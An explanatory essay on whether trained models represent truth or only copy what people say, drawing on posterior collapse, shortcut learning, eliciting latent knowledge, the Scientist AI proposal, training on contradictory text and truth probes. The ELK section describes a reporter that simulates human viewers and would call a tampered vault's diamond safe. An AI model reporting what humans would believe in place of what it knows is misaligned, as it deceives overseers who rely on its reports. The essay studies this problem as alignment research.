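The lighthouse keeper records fog on 60 per cent of days. The table gives the ELBO for a day with a fog entry under three world models, each with a perfect inference network.

| World model | Prior of fog | Probability of a fog entry with fog, without fog | Answer after a fog entry | Reconstruction | Divergence | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused latent | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |
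| Copying solution | 0.6 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.511 | −0.511 |
| Honest but fallible keeper | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.454 | 0.057 | −0.511 |

All three scores are ln 0.6. For the unused latent, the whole penalty comes from reconstruction, because the decoder gives the entry probability 0.6 whatever T is. The copying solution reconstructs the entry perfectly but incurs the same penalty, ln(1/0.6), for moving T from 0.6 to 1. The fallible keeper's model incurs a little of each penalty. On days with a clear-weather entry, all three score ln 0.4. Training cannot separate the three by score, so the result depends on the starting point, the path of training and how easily a network can represent each solution.

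The difference lies in what T contains. Averaged over all days, the unused latent has a divergence of zero and holds no information. The copying solution's average is 0.673 nats, which is all the information in a yes/no entry with these frequencies, but its T adds nothing about the fog beyond the entry. The fallible keeper's model has an average of only 0.086 nats. Its answer also depends on the entry alone, because there is no other evidence here, but further evidence could change it. If an equally fallible ferry captain independently records clear weather on the same day, the probability of fog should fall from 0.67 to 0.40, but the copying solution keeps it at 1.

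The usual checks for posterior collapse would miss this. He and colleagues count a latent as active if the inference network's average output for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. That variance is 0 for the unused latent, about 0.04 for the fallible keeper's model, and 0.24 for the copying solution, so the copying solution looks the least collapsed.

### What the standard remedies do to T

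The simplest remedies lower the weight on the divergence. With weight β, and each model's answers left as they are, the score for a fog entry becomes

ln 0.6 + (1 − β) × divergence

The objective favors the solution with the largest divergence, copying, when β is below 1, and the one with the smallest, the unused latent, when β is above 1. The fallible keeper's divergence lies between them, so no value of β makes it the only best solution. On the Yahoo text, He et al. found that average divergence fell as β rose, with values of 19.1, 6.3, 0.3 and 0.0 at β = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Annealing begins at β = 0, where copying scores 0, the fallible keeper's model −0.454 and the unused latent −0.511. Once β reaches 1, the scores are equal again, so the objective does not push the model away from a copying solution it has already found. The latent may also end up unused, since Lucas et al. found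 that annealed models typically collapse again when ordinary training resumes.

Another remedy, free bits, removes the incentive to reduce the divergence once it is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 nats, the model with the unused latent scores worse on average than the other two, which remain tied. With a threshold of 0.3, the copying solution still scores −0.673, but the fallible keeper's model drops to −0.887 because its latent carries too little information to meet the threshold. To avoid this drop, the designer would have to set the threshold at 0.086 or below, which requires some idea of how reliable the keeper is.

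Alemi and colleagues' method of targeting a particular rate needs the same knowledge, but more precise. They knew the correct rate in their simulation because they had built the data. A target of 0.086 would rule out both extremes for this keeper, but one average target can't suit both a careful diarist and someone who tells tall tales. The target also fixes only how much information T carries, so swapping fog and clear weather in the fallible keeper's model leaves the rate unchanged.

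*Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) keeps the objective and the strong decoder but restricts the inference network's outputs so that they can never match the prior. A yes/no version might allow only probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. This would prevent the network from outputting 0.5 for every entry, but it would also rule out 0.67. With an output of 0.9 after a fog entry, the fallible keeper's model scores −0.66, while the copying solution, which outputs 1 or 0, still scores −0.511.

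Wang and colleagues instead change the decoder so that different values of the latent always give different distributions over the data. This rules out an unused latent and needs no special training objective. But a decoder for the copying solution also meets this condition, since it gives a fog entry probability 1 under one value of the latent and 0 under the other. Latent identifiability, as they call it, is weaker than identifiability of the whole model because it requires only that the latent affect the data. He and colleagues' remedy has a similar limit, because even a perfect inference network would output the copying model's posterior of 1 after a fog entry.

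Weakening the decoder is more promising, but its effect depends on how the sources are connected. In the earlier example of three independent logs, there was fog on 40 per cent of days, and all three logs recorded fog on 33 per cent of days. A strong decoder that reads the earlier entries can match that 33 per cent without T, by giving fog a probability of 0.60 in the first entry, 0.70 in the second and 0.79 in the third, so the correct model loses the advantage that three independent logs gave it. A weak decoder has to predict each entry from T alone, and the correct model, in which T is the fog, then fits best. It gives three fog entries a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.29 if T copies the keeper's log and 0.6³, or 0.22, if T is unused.

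Now suppose that the keeper is the only witness, with the error rates of the fallible keeper in the table, and copies each log entry into a letter to his sister. The log and the letter always agree. A weak decoder again predicts each from T alone, which gives these average scores per day:

| What T represents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unused latent) | −1.35 |
| The fog, with the keeper's true error rates | −1.19 |
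| The keeper's entry (copying solution) | −0.67 |

Copying now scores higher than the other options. T has to account for the agreement between the two documents, and they agree because of what the keeper wrote. With a strong decoder that could read the log when predicting the letter, all three options would score −0.67. Web text contains much quotation and repetition, so hiding part of a document from the decoder will often reward a latent that records what the rest of the document states.

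An informative latent may store more than a text's wording. *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* (2018) tested whether its latent variable for a sentence stored only which words the sentence contained. Reconstructing the list of words from the latent was more accurate than reconstructing the latent from the list, so the latent held other information too. That information could be word order or phrasing, which are also properties of the text, and the test was not designed to show whether the latent represented anything outside the text.

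Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, faced the problem when they tried to make a latent variable represent the method an already trained language model uses to solve a problem, such as which sorting algorithm it follows. The trained model already predicts its own answers without any latent, so leaving the latent unused is optimal under the ELBO from the first step. They also warn that an informative latent might instead encode wording or details of a single problem. Their objective measures improvement over the original model's loss and gives extra weight to words that were hard for that model to predict, since those words often reveal the choice of method. On a set of algorithmic tasks, the resulting latents matched the distinct solution methods.

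In the keeper's log, the hard word to predict is "fog" or "clear". Giving that word extra weight would push T to encode which one he wrote. The method works for solution strategies because the strategy largely determines what the model writes at such points, whereas actual fog only makes a fog entry more likely. Altabaa and Lafferty could also check their result, because they built tasks in which a program can identify the strategy from each solution. They used those labels only for evaluation, not for training. No program can identify T from a log entry.

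## Whether copying people is the cheaper thing to learn

When several solutions fit the data equally well, a network often learns the one that takes the fewest resources. A model of the facts saves resources because one fact can account for thousands of statements that a copying model has to learn separately. Copying also seems to save resources, because the network doesn't have to weigh sources.

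### Networks tend to learn the simplest feature

Suppose a hospital X-rays most of its broken bones with a portable machine that leaves a grey border on the image. A network trained to find fractures in these images can score well by detecting the border, but it will fail at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone. Researchers call this shortcut learning (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes it as relying on superficial correlations that predict the answer, rather than on the causes the designer intended the model to use. The model still performs well on new data of the same kind, so an ordinary test won't expose the problem.

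*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured how strongly networks favour a simple feature when harder ones would work just as well. In its data, one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, the experimenters scrambled some of the features and measured how well the network still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled the complex features but fell to about 0.5 when they scrambled the simple one, so the networks had relied only on the simple feature. The result held across several architectures, optimisers and kinds of regularisation.

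These experiments used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined a feature and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than a language model.

More data can overcome the bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as sending a two-part message: a rule, then the data described using that rule. A learner should leave a simple shortcut for a complex feature only when doing so shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the rule. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved through the same sequence of features as ideal compressors did. Extra data can rule out a crude shortcut, but it can also favor learning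 complicated cues that are unreliable outside the training environment.

### What a constant answer costs

For truth and assertion, we can work out how much there is to gain. Suppose that 95 per cent of stated claims are true, and that the training program could somehow score the network's probability for T with the usual logarithmic score. A network that answers 0.95 to every stated claim loses, on average,

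−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199 nats per claim

A perfect score is zero, so even the exact posterior can't improve on the constant answer by more than 0.199 nats. For comparison, the plain language model that Bowman and colleagues trained on the Penn Treebank had a loss of about 100 nats per sentence. Current models predict text much better, but 0.199 nats is still a small part of their loss per sentence.

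The achievable gain is smaller again, because some doubt remains after weighing the evidence. Suppose nine-tenths of claims come from reliable sources and the rest from unreliable ones:

| Source | Share of claims | True | Loss from always answering 0.95 | Loss with the right probability for each type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 99% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| Unreliable | 10% | 59% | 1.259 | 0.677 |
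| All | 100% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.118 |

Telling the two kinds of source apart reduces the average loss by 0.080 nats per claim, and nearly three-quarters of that reduction comes from the unreliable tenth of claims. Suppose that one claim in 10,000 is a company's assurance about a dangerous product, and that such assurances are true only 5 per cent of the time. On these claims, the constant answer has an average loss of 2.85 nats, and the correct answer of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.20. Learning to recognise them would therefore reduce the average loss over all claims by less than 0.0003 nats, although these may be the claims on which a user most needs a good answer.

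Always answering 0.95 also passes the common check for calibration overall, because 95 per cent of the claims are true, even though the network is badly wrong about the companies. Copying with near-certainty would score worse, since answering 0.999 every time would raise the average loss to 0.346.

Kasetty and colleagues' account suggests that a learner with enough data would do better than the constant. A 1,000-bit rule that separates the two kinds of source saves as many bits as it takes to write down after about 8,600 claims. A rule of the same length that picks out the companies' assurances needs about 2.6 million claims, and the web contains far more than that. The calculation leaves out the limited computation available for each answer and the large number of separate rules a learner would need if every kind of liar required its own.

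It also assumes that the training program can score T, but in ordinary text T affects the loss only by helping to predict statements.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers have studied this situation in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network picks out concepts from an input and logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training often checks only the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which such a system reaches high accuracy with concepts that don't mean what its designers intended. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the system reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training answers but its probabilities for the concepts differ from the true ones.

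In a standard exercise, a network sees two handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that the network can read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, getting the sum right without learning to read digits. Ordinary gradient training won't correct this, because the solution already has the best possible score.

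*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If 1s and 2s only appeared together, with the sum 3, a network could read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 and still get every sum right. A pair of 1s with the sum 2 would break the symmetry. But Marconato and colleagues concluded that reasoning shortcuts are hard to deal with, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding their risk.

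A truth variable T is much like the digits. The digit corresponds to T, the sum to the statement, and the rules of arithmetic to the world model's account of how people come to say things. If T comes to mean "people believe x", the model can still correctly predict what people say.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* resolves the ambiguity with a single labelled image of each digit. This works because handwritten 8s look alike. True claims don't resemble each other in this way, so telling a network that "the lake froze" is true does very little to help it recognize a true claim about a dam.

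Spurious correlations may also hide the failure from a monitor. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* varied the strength of these correlations in language models and found that they undermine common methods of detecting hallucination, including those based on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers and probes of its internal state.

### Two reporters with the same score

A similar tie holds between the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report on camera tampering. In its main example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts the video. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the predictor and the people who write the training answers both reason with networks of variables in which arrows run from cause to effect, like the arrow from the frozen lake to the diary. The people's network has a variable for where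 the diamond is. The predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

The honest reporter, called the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. The human simulator instead runs the people's network on the forecast video and the actions. If the developers train only on scenes that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people misjudge even one training scene, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

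Christiano and colleagues considered whether better labels could separate a truthful reporter from one that simulates a person. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these scenes wrong. One that simulates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right, but it would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

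*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the thorough viewer into a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe in that history. The person does perfect Bayesian inference with their own model and then puts the result into words. For claims in text, simulating this person would work if they had read the same record as the system and understood the world equally well, because the answer would be the posterior for T. The simulation goes wrong where the system has evidence or understanding that the person lacks.

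The report then tries to favor the direct translator by adding a penalty to the training score. The obvious thing to penalize is complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. The report's counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size but the dictionary gets longer, for example when the predictor describes the world in atoms or fields and the question is how many people are in a room. At some size, the dictionary becomes more complex than the human model.

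A penalty on computation time is more promising. The human simulator must do new inference for every question, while the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation. Very hard questions may not help either, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the penalty work.

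Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has computed the final video, on the grounds that the diamond's position is settled earlier. But what people will believe can be settled earlier still. A robber might tamper with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and steal the diamond only later. A reporter penalised for waiting could then say that the diamond is safe, because it can already predict what a viewer will think.

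These penalties work against the human simulator because it is fairly complex. The copying solution needs no model of human reasoning, because it reads the answer from the record. A penalty on complexity or computation would therefore favour copying over nearly any alternative. An inference network is already under pressure to limit computation, since its purpose is to answer in one pass.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with overseers of varying quality, tells the model how good each overseer is, and then asks for the answers that an ideal overseer would approve. The method relies on the model extrapolating from better human judgement to the truth, but the model might instead extrapolate to a more polished version of human judgement.

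### Ten thousand bits against one thousand

Christiano's 2021 post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives illustrative figures for the extra bits a model needs to answer honestly or to imitate people. Suppose the model's description of the world takes a trillion bits. To answer honestly, it also needs rules for putting that description into natural language, which take perhaps 10,000 bits. To answer as a person would, it only needs to point to the people who write the training answers, whom it already describes. That might take 1,000 bits. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, the imitating model would start with 2^9,000 times the weight of the honest one.

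The companion post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives the same reason in terms of reuse. An AI that already has to predict people for its main task can use that ability to answer questions. The post also reports Christiano's impression that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly anyway, because honest answering seems to them more natural to learn.

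Christiano proposed a way to offset the bits needed to specify the language rules. The model would have two outputs, one honest and one imitating people, which must agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Training would first fix both outputs and half of the world model, then fill in the other half, including how people talk, so that the two outputs agree. If only one in 2^10,000 random models of people would use language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. This offsets the 10,000 bits needed for the language rules, so the total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for plain imitation.

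So this step only produces a tie, and Christiano did not believe it could do more. To break the tie, he proposed adding cases where ordinary labellers make a mistake and a more careful process catches it. Imitating the ordinary labellers would then fit the data badly, and imitating the careful process would take more bits, say 2,000. He called the assumptions behind this somewhat heroic. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with him, found many problems with the proposal and patched some of them.

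### One fact behind many statements

Bengio and colleagues expect the opposite in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI. They assume that, with enough data, the models with the most posterior weight will typically give latent facts a central role, though these models may also include records of what people said. Facts usually cause beliefs and beliefs cause statements, so a model that includes the facts should predict the statements better than one that treats each statement as an unexplained event.

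Their example is the claim that compound C has property P. If the claim is true, that one fact helps to explain papers, patents and safety notices written in several languages by authors who never met. A model that hasn't learned the fact has to account for each context separately. Facts also constrain one another, so settling one changes which others are plausible, whereas contradictory statements can coexist.

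Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the meaning of the variables. They expect one shared representation to be the most compact, because the words that name a latent fact are the words people use to assert it. If the variable "C has property P" drifted to some other meaning, it might match part of the record, but it would generally fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements that bear on the claim. The model would then need extra description to make up for the misfit.

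By Christiano's figures, the honest model needs 10,000 bits for a dictionary because it describes the world in its own terms. The Scientist AI's variables are named by sentences, so its dictionary may be much shorter, but it would still be an open question what those sentences mean to the predictor.

The paper assumes these claims rather than proving them from its framework. One test it suggests is to inspect samples from the Explainer, the component that proposes latent statements relevant to a question. The paper also says it only partly addresses eliciting latent knowledge, since a network could hold beliefs it never expresses as statements.

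### Whether common belief would do as well

The compression argument compares facts with individual acts of communication. A variable for what most people believe is a stronger alternative to facts than any single act of communication, because it too can explain many statements at once. It also fits the wording of the assumption, since Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world other than a communication act as factual, which includes what people believe. A model built mainly out of beliefs could therefore meet the assumption and still give the consensus answer when asked what is true.

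Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Ten communities independently form a view of it, each with probability 0.9 of being right, and a hundred people in each community write down its view. Encoding the thousand statements separately takes 1,000 bits. Using one belief variable for each community reduces this to 10 bits, and adding a truth variable that explains why the communities tend to agree reduces it to about 5.7. The belief variables therefore account for 990 of the roughly 994 bits saved.

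| Independent communities | Bits to describe their beliefs separately | Bits with a shared truth variable | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.69 | 4.31 |

Adding speakers to each community increases what the belief variables save but not what the truth variable saves. With one community, the truth variable saves nothing, as with the writers who all listened to the same radio bulletin. Still, a saving of 4.3 bits a claim comes to over four million bits across a million claims, far more than should be needed to state that communities usually get things right. An ideal compressor would therefore keep both kinds of variable. A network with little capacity, or one early in its training, would probably learn the beliefs first and might not go on to learn the truth variable.

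Independent communities can also agree because they share an illusion. Peoples who had no contact with one another could all conclude from watching the sky that the Sun goes round the Earth. The variable that best compresses their statements is "it looks from the ground as if x", which isn't T either. Representing T helps the model only when it also has other evidence to predict, such as telescope observations or the tables astronomers use to predict the planets.

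Language gives some support to Bengio and colleagues here. A model in which "x" meant "most people believe x" would predict badly what follows a phrase such as "contrary to popular belief". Text that corrects a misconception should push a model to represent what is true separately from what most people believe, but the model has no such text to learn from when nobody has corrected the misconception in writing.

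Compression can also reproduce human errors. The Alignment Research Center reviewed proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, some of which would compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer a set of questions. The Center's counterexample is that the shortest code may be based on what people would expect, since it can discard everything in the predictor that means nothing to a human. Its answers would then contain the mistakes people make. The Center wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a code, and thought a practical compressor would probably translate the predictor's state faithfully in some places and imitate people in others.

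All of these comparisons depend on how internally consistent the false account is. Isolated mistakes take many bits to describe, but a popular error with consistent supporting claims may compress as well as the truth does. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tests this case by training models on coherent falsehoods.

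## What language models trained on contradictory text learn

Researchers can study how a language model handles contradictory text by writing the text themselves and training a model on nothing else. For the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems of four kinds, such as factoring and differentiation, with worked solutions in English. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with no indication of which is correct or who wrote them.

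In one version of the text, each wrong solution contains a randomly chosen error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to one kind of problem follow the same false rule, as they might in a textbook with a systematic mistake.

### Counting every wrong answer

The usual test in such experiments counts how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, the average in the random version, and a model has learned only that half of the solutions in its training text are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the total probability the model gives to correct solutions is no higher than their frequency in the text.

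Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [ P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution i) ]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50 per cent, however many wrong solutions there are. He trained models of four sizes, measured in parameters, the weights that training adjusts. These are averages over four runs:

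| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution wins the pair | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

A model with 86 million parameters assigns correct solutions 59.0 per cent of the probability against random errors, nine points above their frequency in the text. It scores 87.4 per cent on the pairwise test, 37 points above chance, so that test overstates the effect about fourfold. On a second collection of problems, from a different generator, the share was 59.4 per cent at the same model size.

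The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in their text. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on error-free text, about a third of its probability still went to wrong solutions.

The models gave the single, consistent false rule about as much weight as the truth, with a correct share between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. The share is below 50 partly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, it is between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

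When one version was more common, the models followed it, as the consensus solution does. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution more probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs. When 80 per cent did, the figure was 90 per cent. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution. A majority of random errors had less effect. With four of them to every correct solution, the correct share was 36.1 per cent, where frequency alone would give 20.

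Bengio and colleagues expect a model to favor facts over false claims because facts have to fit with one another, but each problem in this training text stands alone. On the web, a false rule for multiplication would conflict with receipts, engineering tables and computer output. The experiment therefore covers the case where nothing else in the text helps to show whether a claim is true, much like the town that depended on one radio bulletin.

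Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, where facts are more interconnected. He took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made copies in which names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture assigned a higher probability to the original than to the copy in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. Consistent renaming preserves the relations between the names, so here too little in the text favours the original.

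### Errors that a model can predict

In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov explained the effect by compression, saying that a model favours the truth because scattered errors take more bits to describe. He has withdrawn the two experiments he offered as evidence for this.

In one experiment, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Moving from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct share only went from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The pairwise score rose because the second rule split the probability of the wrong answers in two, so the increase was weaker support than it looked.

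The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which adds a number from a fixed table to the true product. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe, so the correct share should rise with the table's length. With tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries, the share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when only the wrong answer in the text counted. When every answer the table could produce counted, the shares were 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. A model that hasn't learned a long table spreads its guesses over the entries, which raises the correct share on the first measure without showing a preference for the truth.

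A third experiment avoids this confusion. It scores the correct solution against the same kind of list every time, about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem, and changes only how the training text picks one of them. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the text picks the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem, a rule the models failed to learn | 54.8% |
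| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The easier it was for the model to predict the error, the less probability it gave the correct answer. Random and one-digit errors gave similar results in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. This suggests that testimony from a source whose errors follow a learnable pattern, such as a lobby group or a popular myth, is harder to filter out than testimony from a source whose errors are random.

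A share below 50 per cent could mean that the model moved towards the false answers, or only that it became less sure of the correct one, and the saved results can't distinguish these. Compared only with the wrong answer that the text's rule picks, the correct answer still had a 65.1 per cent share. It is also unexplained why the correct share stayed above 50 per cent for the table of length one, which is a single consistent rule. This is one person's work on formal mathematics, with models far smaller than commercial ones. It neither confirms nor refutes the compression argument for the Scientist AI, since Krestnikov himself now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments and not as something they measured.

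### How a network can come to separate true from false

Krestnikov measured only his models' outputs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) investigated why a network trained to predict the next word would internally represent whether a statement is true.

True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to later write that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

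They offer a count from 2,913 news articles as evidence. Annotators had marked about 2 per cent of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A truthful article that reports that two things did not happen can therefore contain two events marked false.

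To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues built a very small artificial language. Each example has four words, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", which pair two countries with their capitals. With probability ρ both capitals are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the capitals can check the first pair and use the result to decide how confident to be about the last word. With very many possible answers, the average saving on that word is

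−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats when half the examples are correct and 0.056 nats when 99 per cent are.

Researchers traced how a one-layer network learned to distinguish correct country-capital pairs from incorrect ones. When the network reads "France", it adds its stored code for Paris and subtracts the code for France. When it reads "Paris", it adds the code for France and subtracts the code for Paris, so the contributions from a correct pair largely cancel. If the text instead pairs "France" with "Rome", the codes for France, Italy, Paris and Rome are all left over, and the total contains more large numbers.

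The network then rescales the total to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. After a correct pair, little is left over, so rescaling magnifies the signal for the next answer and the network confidently predicts "Tokyo". After a false pair, what is left over takes up most of the fixed length, so the network spreads its prediction more evenly across possible answers. A flat boundary can separate true pairs from false ones only after normalisation.

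The network developed this ability late. When 99 per cent of the training examples were correct, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a classifier could use its internal state to tell true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. Small networks trained on English sentences about real people and places, again in pairs that were either both true or both false, went through the same stages.

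Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, though they don't claim that large models use the same mechanism. The correct ending to a sentence about which language a person speaks was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal state towards the average state for true sentences raised the probability of the correct ending again. So the model's prediction of what a text will assert depends partly on something like an estimate of how truthful the text has been so far. An inference network would need such an estimate to weigh a source.

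In the artificial language, the "true" capital is only the one that appears most often with its country. If most of the examples had paired Australia with Sydney, the network would have stored Sydney and treated "Australia, Canberra" as a sign of an unreliable text. The mechanism distinguishes usual statements from unusual ones, so it would work as well for the consensus solution as for the correct one.

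### Probes and their controls

Current language models have no separate truth variable, so the evidence from them is indirect. Researchers look for something like one in the activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it reads. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. In the supervised version, researchers label statements true or false and train the probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. The simplest probe averages the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, then scores a new statement by where its activations fall between the two averages.

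In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues' probe separated true sentences from altered ones with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and late layers. But accuracy on ordinary facts doesn't show whether a probe is detecting truth, common opinion or familiar wording.

Familiar wording is the easiest of these to rule out. "Latvia" is a likely word after "the city of Riga is located in", and it also makes the sentence true, so a probe could do well on such sentences just by detecting likely words. In "the city of Riga is not located in Latvia", the likely word makes the sentence false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, retested several kinds of probe on 16 open models using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, about half of them negated in this way.

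The dataset also included statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." These read like ordinary sentences, but a model can't have learned anything about them. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled them true or false. The same probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on and worse on the other two. Asking the model directly sometimes worked better.

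Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace these failures to three assumptions behind most probes: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale, that the last word of a sentence is enough, and that people's labels record what the model has learned. Their probe has three outputs, for true, false and neither, and uses every word. It transferred better between topics, and the directions it found for truth and falsehood were far from opposite. This matters because a truth variable has to distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

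They then tested whether the model uses what the probe finds by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. They compared the change in probability for the correct word with the change for a random word of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for the simple averaging probe. A 2024 probe that models negation separately scored 0.41 even though it transferred poorly, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable guide to truth.

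These controls address plausible wording and ignorance, but not common misconceptions. The labels came from a gazetteer, a drug database and a dictionary, and informed opinion agrees with such sources on simple facts of this kind. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented names may also poorly represent real gaps in knowledge. Their models had at most about 14 billion parameters.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

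One way to separate what a model says from what it represents is to train it to give wrong answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned 96 models, meaning it trained existing models further on a narrow task. The models learn to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in a question and to make a particular systematic mistake when the name is Bob. For addition, the mistake is to accept a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one.

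The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's next answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes. The researchers scored each probe by its chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best probe closed about three-quarters of the gap between them.

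Bob's addition rule requires the true sum, so a model has to compute the truth before it can get the answer wrong. This could explain some of the results, but not all of them. In another task, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob just checks the second sentence for words such as "not" or "never". The best probe recovered 86 per cent of the gap there too.

Two of the twelve tasks resemble the failures discussed here, but neither gave a clear result. In one, Bob counts a city as a capital if it is the largest in its region, which is the mistake people make about Philadelphia. The models hardly learned this error. A probe trained on Bob's answers ranked true statements above false ones with a score of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for Alice, so there was almost no gap to recover. In the other, a science quiz with a passage for each question, Bob accepts an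 answer if it appears in the passage, which is almost the copying solution. The probes recovered only 26 to 47 per cent of the gap, but the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, so these percentages are weak evidence either way.

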